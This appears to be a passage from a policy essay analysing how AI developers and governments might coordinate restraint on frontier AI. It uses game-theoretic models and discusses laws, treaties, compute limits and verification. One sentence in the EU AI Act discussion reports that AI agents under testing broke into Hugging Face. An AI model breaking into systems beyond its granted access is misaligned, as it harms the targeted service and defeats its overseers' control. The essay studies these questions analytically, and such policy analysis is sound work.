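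The step Anthropic took alone requires it to give up some secrecy but not to slow down, and it still helps rivals. Restraint lasted in Fudenberg and Koh's model because each firm could see what the other was doing, and evaluators who can publish their findings make that easier. OpenAI has since complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

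### How rivals and governments responded

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. This gives some support to the idea of a race to the top. Musk also backed Amodei, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, though more cautiously.

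Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His example shows that a company can postpone a release without an agreement, but separate decisions like this may not add up to enough restraint, because each company considers only its own model and its own losses.

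Trump rejected the idea. Axios reported that he thought a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed, and he stressed competition with China. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China dismissed the appeals as a Cold War tactic. That reaction is unsurprising, given Amodei's wish to keep the American lead.

On 25 September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with the next exchange due by November. China's statement called it simply an AI dialogue. The channel can stop one state from mistaking an accident for an attack and gives both a place to discuss limits, but neither has agreed to any restraint.

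Four days later Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. Such a promise makes no difference to a developer in a prisoner's dilemma, but it could help developers in an assurance game if the auditors' findings showed each one that the others were keeping their word.

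Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) observes that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. On 30 November Amodei published the sequel, in which he asks Congress to impose much of what he had proposed. He still considers a halt "infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman replied the same day with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They propose that developers prove their safeguards at successive thresholds, and say that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future.

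### Whether the appeals serve the incumbents

Companies seldom ask the state to restrain them, so it is reasonable to wonder what they gain when they do. *'I told you so' will be too late*, a Financial Times column carried by the Irish Times, lists several suspected motives. The leaders may want to make a ruinously expensive race cheaper, form a cartel with regulators on its side, head off stricter rules, or advertise their importance to national security.

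David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argues that audits and embedded evaluators are fixed costs, which a large company with one family of models can afford but a small company with many custom models cannot. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss how to align the officials who would have the power to shut it down.

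Whether Sacks's objection applies depends on how legislators write the rules. Anthropic recommends in its own policy that smaller developers be spared unnecessary burdens, and a threshold based on capability would exempt most custom models. But it could also exempt small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, which safety advocates worry about too. Le Pogam's objection is harder to answer, because a power to block training could be used for political ends, and none of the proposals removes that danger.

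The companies can also point to what they have given up. OpenAI shelved a finished model. It also said it would not sell shares to the public in 2026 while its safety work continued (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Anthropic's record is more mixed. It raised $81.3 billion on 19 November in the largest share offering in history, eleven days before Amodei's essay about the delay. A sceptic could say that the company became cautious only after raising the money, though Amodei had been calling for a slowdown since September.

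The leaders' motives are probably mixed. Ben Goertzel, a veteran AI researcher, finds much of what they say reasonable but thinks their sincere worry is thoroughly mixed with self-interest (*The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, 2026).

A developer's self-interest in regulation is not evidence that the danger is invented. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, each developer would have a selfish reason to want a rule binding both, because the danger was real. The Financial Times column adds that states rightly regulate banks, drug makers and nuclear power, even though established firms in those industries also benefit from rules that newcomers find hard to meet.

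A cartel and a safety agreement would both slow the leading companies down, but their terms would differ. Companies that mainly wanted to protect their profits would prefer to limit who may enter the market, choose their own auditors and publish little. If they mainly feared their own models, they would accept limits that fall hardest on the most capable systems and let outsiders publish unwelcome findings. On paper, Amodei's proposals look more like a safety agreement. The evaluators at Anthropic had been at work for less than three months by the end of November, and the first report that embarrasses the company will be a better test of its intentions than the essays.

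## Arrangements that could make precaution collective

Each company that paused in 2026 decided for itself when to stop and restart, and none could make its rivals do the same. To make restraint collective, an arrangement has to change what a developer gains by racing or what it can know about its rivals. Some arrangements change only what developers can know about each other, so they help only those that already want to hold back together.

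### One law for every company in a market

A law that holds every company selling in a country to the same standard keeps careful companies from losing customers there to careless ones. Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic law than about international restraint, because states exist partly to solve coordination problems. He thinks it reasonable to forbid a step that might kill everyone until a neutral third party has certified that the developer meets clear safety standards. The developer's safety case should be at least as detailed as those that regulators require for nuclear power or commercial flight.

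Californian legislators tried something similar in 2024 with a bill called SB 1047. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties, and take reasonable care to prevent that harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) describes the bill's aim as reducing the danger from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". An industry group dismissed this as speculative fiction, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

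A year later he signed a milder law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state, and send it summaries of any risk assessments of models they use only internally. New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version largely follows California's law. Illinois has recently added its own law.

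The California and New York laws reflect the weak claim, that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. They require developers to disclose more to outsiders, but a developer that reports a serious danger can usually still go ahead. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would also matter little to a company that expected to gain a lead worth billions.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, describes it as an official application of the precautionary principle, which is partly right. If a developer uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train a general-purpose model, the Act presumes, without first requiring evidence of danger, that the model poses a systemic risk, and the developer has to argue otherwise. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, keep it secure and report serious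 incidents. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion.

The recommended precaution is weaker than this knowledge condition. Unlike the maker of a drug or pesticide, a developer of such a model needs no permission to release it, although the European Commission can demand its withdrawal afterwards. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at the time. Druzin and colleagues object that the Act does not directly address the risk of extinction. That is true of its binding articles, but its preamble lists problems of control among the systemic risks.

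In June 2026 Amodei called for governments to have the power to block dangerous AI (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). None of the laws in Europe, California or New York requires a developer to get approval before training a more capable model. A law that did would still leave companies elsewhere free to continue, unless they wanted to sell in that market.

### Promises that depend on the others

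A developer that makes a conditional commitment promises to hold back if the others do. The commitment does not change the danger of AI development or the reward for it, but it protects the developer from being the only one to hold back.

This is enough in an assurance game. In the earlier game between two developers, where a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, each would race only because it feared being the only one to hold back. Once both have promised to hold back if the other does, each gets 40 by keeping the promise and 10 by breaking it, so neither needs a court to make it comply.

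With a loss of 300, the game was a prisoner's dilemma. Joint restraint was worth 47 to each developer, while racing alone was worth 66. Both developers would gladly sign the same promise, but each would then gain 19 by breaking it. The promise would work here too if a court could enforce it, because the developers would be choosing between 47 each with an agreement and 20 each without one. Companies can sometimes rely on a court to enforce their agreements, but the United States and China cannot.

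Carlsmith thinks people are too quick to assume a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If the rival is going to rush, you have reason to rush too. If it holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, and a better place in the world order may not be worth that. He warns that a government can cause its rival to rush by assuming that it will.

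He also points out that some players may fit neither game. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary will race whatever others do, and would not prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race. Conditional promises cannot persuade it to slow down, because it sees nothing to gain from mutual restraint.

Treaties often contain a minimum-participation clause, under which they bind nobody until enough states have joined. If a treaty among ten states needs eight members, the clause lets each state in an assurance game sign without fear of restraining itself almost alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would rather be one of the two that stay out and benefit from the others' restraint. Requiring all ten to join removes that temptation, because the treaty then takes effect only if no state stays out, but it also gives every state a veto. Members could still cheat after the treaty took effect.

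### Lines that everyone can see

In the threshold experiments, groups nearly always failed when nobody knew exactly where the danger began. If developers instead agree on their own limit, each can see when another has exceeded it and respond.

In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose using tests for dangerous capabilities to decide when developers should pause. When a model fails the tests, its developer pauses some of its work, and the other developers, once notified, pause related work. They resume only after they have studied the capability and put adequate safeguards in place. This could lead developers to test more honestly. A developer that pauses alone after a bad result lets its rivals get ahead, so it has a reason not to test thoroughly. If its rivals must pause too, a bad result puts it at much less of a disadvantage.

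A capability test requires someone to build the model first, whereas computing power is easier to measure in advance. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre suggests a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations for training, a hundred times the European threshold, and a separate limit on the speed at which a system may run. In his example, the American government tells companies based in the United States, doing business there or using American-made chips to stop any training run that might exceed the limit. It then encourages other countries to do the same.

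A fixed limit on computing power allows more capable models as developers find more efficient methods. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer who stays within the limit could in two years match what takes eight times as much computing power today. To hold capability constant, regulators would have to cut the limit to an eighth in that time. They could use computing power to decide which models to test, and use the test results to decide whether to stop.

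### Checking that nobody cheats

Verification can help in both kinds of game. In an assurance game, it gives each developer more reason to believe that the others are holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, it reduces what a developer can gain by cheating before the others respond.

Suppose that payoffs build up evenly over the contest, and that a developer starts racing as soon as it catches the other cheating. With a loss of 300, the cheat's payoff builds up at a rate of 66 until it is caught and 20 afterwards, compared with 47 for keeping the agreement. A developer therefore gains by cheating only if it stays secret for more than about 59 per cent of the contest. But if a short lead were enough to win everything, even quick detection might come too late.

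Amodei considers resident evaluators the key to verifying any commitment about pace, and compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's staff. But his version is voluntary, whereas a bank cannot choose its supervisor or remove an inconvenient one. If AI companies pick their own evaluators, lenient evaluators will find work more easily than strict ones.

Evaluators are unlikely to get the same access to a rival state's secret projects. Computing power leaves more physical evidence, because frontier training requires large data centres that use a lot of electricity. The most advanced chips also depend on a few companies, such as ASML, which makes the manufacturing equipment, and TSMC, which makes the chips. Inspectors could count chips and visit data centres. Carlsmith also mentions technical tools that could show where a chip is, limit which other chips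 it connects to, meter its use or confirm what kind of training took place.

Inspection alone is not enough if a state can expel the inspectors. Carlsmith suggests the parties might need the threat of attack as a last resort, and might even build approved data centres where the other side could easily strike them. This would reduce what a state could gain by breaking the agreement, but it has the dangers of the sabotage strategy that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose.

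### Penalties for staying out

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows how a treaty can change states' incentives. It took effect only after at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of these chemicals, had joined. Its members then had to stop trading in the controlled chemicals with states that stayed out. Scott Barrett, one of the economists who ran the threshold experiments, has argued that such trade restrictions made joining attractive once enough others had joined.

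In the two-developer game, suppose a developer that holds back can penalize one that races. To deter racing, the penalty has to exceed what the racer would gain by racing alone instead of also holding back.

| Loss each player expects from a catastrophe | Gain from racing while the other holds back | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sees no danger) | 40 | More than 40 |
| 300 (prisoner's dilemma) | 19 | More than 19 |
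| 1,000 (assurance game) | −30 | None |

A large enough penalty can therefore influence even a government that thinks the danger is imaginary. But if both players race, nobody is left to impose the penalty, so a joint race is still stable. The Montreal Protocol needed both its participation clause, which protected the first members from acting alone, and its trade ban, which gave the remaining states a reason to join. From 1990 a fund also helped poorer countries pay to comply. Every member of the United Nations has now joined.

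AI resembles this case in that a few countries control something the others need. States that agreed on limits could withhold advanced chips and manufacturing equipment from those that refused. But the United States already restricts China's access to chips to stay ahead, and a penalty China suffers anyway gives it no reason to join. The United States would have to offer to relax the controls in return for verified restraint, giving up part of its advantage. China can also respond by making better chips of its own.

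Countries also gave up less by restraining themselves in the ozone case. Chemical companies could develop substitutes, and the American government's own analysis found that cutting the chemicals would benefit the United States more than it cost, even if no other country cut them. A state that wants superintelligence for military dominance has no obvious substitute. Narrower AI systems could supply some of the medical and economic benefits, so a treaty that allowed them would need smaller penalties.

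The moratorium on recombinant DNA research worked without penalties. In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and researchers largely complied. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for experiments with greater possible danger. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued guidelines the following year and later relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated.

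The biologists gave up only a few months' work, and little money was at stake. Many also depended on public grants, which gave the later guidelines force, although the American ones did not bind private companies that worked without federal money. AI development now resembles this case mainly in how few groups work at the frontier and in the idea of matching containment to danger. But private companies do most frontier AI research, and no single funder has similar power over them, although chip suppliers come close.

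*The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* finds a surprisingly varied record of delay and restraint, including for strategically promising technologies that people once thought nearly inevitable. It argues that historians probably undercount such cases because technologies that nobody deployed are hard to study. This record is some reason to doubt that a race is inevitable, but many of the technologies that states gave up may have been less valuable than they looked. The paper does not claim that restraint on AI would be easy or wise.

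### Whether states already have a duty to act

A treaty takes years to negotiate. Druzin and colleagues argue that states need not wait for one, because international law already obliges them to regulate AI as a possible threat to human survival. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Precaution is a general principle of international law, which covers public health and dangerous technologies as well as the environment.
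2. Under the right to life, a state must protect people from foreseeable threats, including those that private companies create and those that cross its borders.
3. Many experts consider extinction from AI possible, and a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for ignoring a threat that is serious and irreversible.
4. States must therefore assess the danger and regulate AI development.

Lawyers disagree about whether precaution is a general principle of international law that applies beyond the environment. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had yet recognised it as a general principle of law, and some scholars confine it to the environment. In a 2010 dispute over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice declined to read it as reversing the burden of proof. However, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held in 2024 that states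 must apply the precautionary approach to marine pollution from greenhouse gases, though that case also concerned the environment.

The second step has better support. The United Nations Human Rights Committee says states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, even if nobody has died. In a case against Australia, it considered dangers from rising seas that were 10 to 15 years away. The European Court of Human Rights has sometimes required a "real and immediate risk", but in cases about dangerous activities it has expected states to have rules on licensing, security and supervision before anything goes wrong.

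A court that accepted the whole argument might still not order a pause. States have some freedom in how they protect life, and Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation open. A government could point to its transparency law and say it had done its duty. It could also say that AI saves lives, since UNESCO encourages states to use it to protect the right to life. As with Steel's consistency test, the duty to protect life would then apply to delaying the technology as well as to the technology itself. The argument is more useful against a government that has not assessed the danger at all.

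Enforcement is a greater difficulty. Human rights law binds states directly and companies only through states. Druzin and colleagues propose bringing complaints to human rights bodies, as campaigners have done over climate change. The European Court of Human Rights could hear a case against Britain, where Google DeepMind is based. But the United States does not accept individual complaints to the Human Rights Committee or the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, and China has never ratified the covenant that the committee monitors. No human rights court can therefore give a binding order to the United States or China, the two states that matter most. The United Nations General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, as it did on climate change. It would not need either state's consent, but both could ignore the opinion.

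The principle may be more useful as a defence. If a group of states blocked AI products from a country that refused limits, that country might complain under trade law. The World Trade Organization's appeal judges have accepted that a government may act in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources. They have also held that precaution does not override the text of a trade agreement, so the states would still need to base their measures on an assessment of the risk.

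### Progress that needs few chips

Limits on computing power do not stop people from finding better algorithms. Carlsmith considers this one of the main reasons to doubt international restraint. Suppose the leading developers stop, while a secret project with a fraction of their computing power starts from the same algorithms and keeps improving them. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every 5 to 14 months. At those rates, the project would catch up in the following times.

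| Secret project's share of the leaders' computing power | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 1% | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |

Algorithmic progress might slow during a pause, because fewer people would work on it and they would have fewer chips for experiments, but it might also speed up if AI did the research. States could try to police the research, but one state can hardly check what a rival's scientists are working on. Carlsmith compares the problem to the Soviet Union's huge biological weapons programme, which continued for years under a treaty that lacked effective verification. He also fears the surveillance that would be needed to rule out every secret project.

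One reply is to limit experiments instead of ideas. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, by the blogger felipecalerof, recommends capping the computing power that companies use for internal research and development. Inspectors could check such a cap at known data centres more easily than they could check researchers' ideas, but it would not limit computing at hidden ones. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably prevent the most dangerous development for at least a few years, but is much more doubtful about a pause of several decades.

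### Who decides when to resume

It is easier to agree on a halt than on the conditions for ending it. Within one country, a developer can show its evidence to a regulator that does not compete with it and keeps its secrets. Carlsmith sees no equally neutral body for rival states. If the United States had to show an international agency how its next system worked, it would expect some of the staff to pass the details to China. Those details could speed up secret projects and shorten the time the pause was meant to gain.

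The parties could share their algorithms, but the leader would lose much of its advantage. They could refuse all further development, but safety research could then never lead to an approved system, and states that wanted the benefits would have less reason to join. Carlsmith hopes that AI might help to check a system without revealing how it works. Until someone shows that this is possible, an agreement could set a date for reviewing the halt and let each party withdraw after giving notice. That would be less secure than a permanent ban, but more states might sign it.

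### Concentrated power

A body strong enough to stop AI development everywhere could abuse its power. Carlsmith worries less about domestic regulators, because they do not need to control the technology they approve, just as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them. He worries more about plans for a single international project, or for one country to enforce restraint through military supremacy, because the same people would control the most powerful AI and decide who else could have it.

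He suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring openness and setting time limits on their powers. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes giving the authority to certify or restrict the most dangerous systems to a body that works with the United Nations and has legitimacy beyond any one coalition. This would make it harder for one country to take control, but a broader membership brings more vetoes and more people who might leak secrets.

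An unrestrained race can also concentrate power in whichever company or state wins. The objection therefore applies much more to some forms of restraint than to others. A limit that several states check and enforce separately is less likely to concentrate power than a joint project with one set of leaders.

### A stock of unused advances

Critics also fear that progress would be more sudden after a pause, because chips and ideas could accumulate during it and capabilities might then jump when it ended. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on training leads to faster progress later only if someone suddenly lifts or evades it and developers can then largely catch up with where they would have been.

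Suppose the computing power available for a single training run grows fourfold each year, but a limit holds the amount developers may use constant for two years. Removing the limit all at once would allow a sixteenfold increase. Regulators could instead double the limit four times, with tests after each step. Gradual steps help little if the agreement collapses, so the risk of a sudden jump is greatest when a pause depends on one government staying in office. Limits on chip production would also make that jump smaller than limits on training alone, because fewer chips would accumulate during the pause.

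### Competition law

Competition law may forbid companies from agreeing on a slower pace of development, because such an agreement would restrict what they sell, as a cartel does. The exemption Amodei wants would therefore have to be narrow.

The legal risk depends on how the developers coordinate. A direct agreement about the pace of development is the hardest to defend. Sharing test results or containment methods is easier to defend, if the developers do not also exchange commercial plans. In one version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, the law requires developers to run the tests and pause if a model fails, so they would not need to agree with one another.
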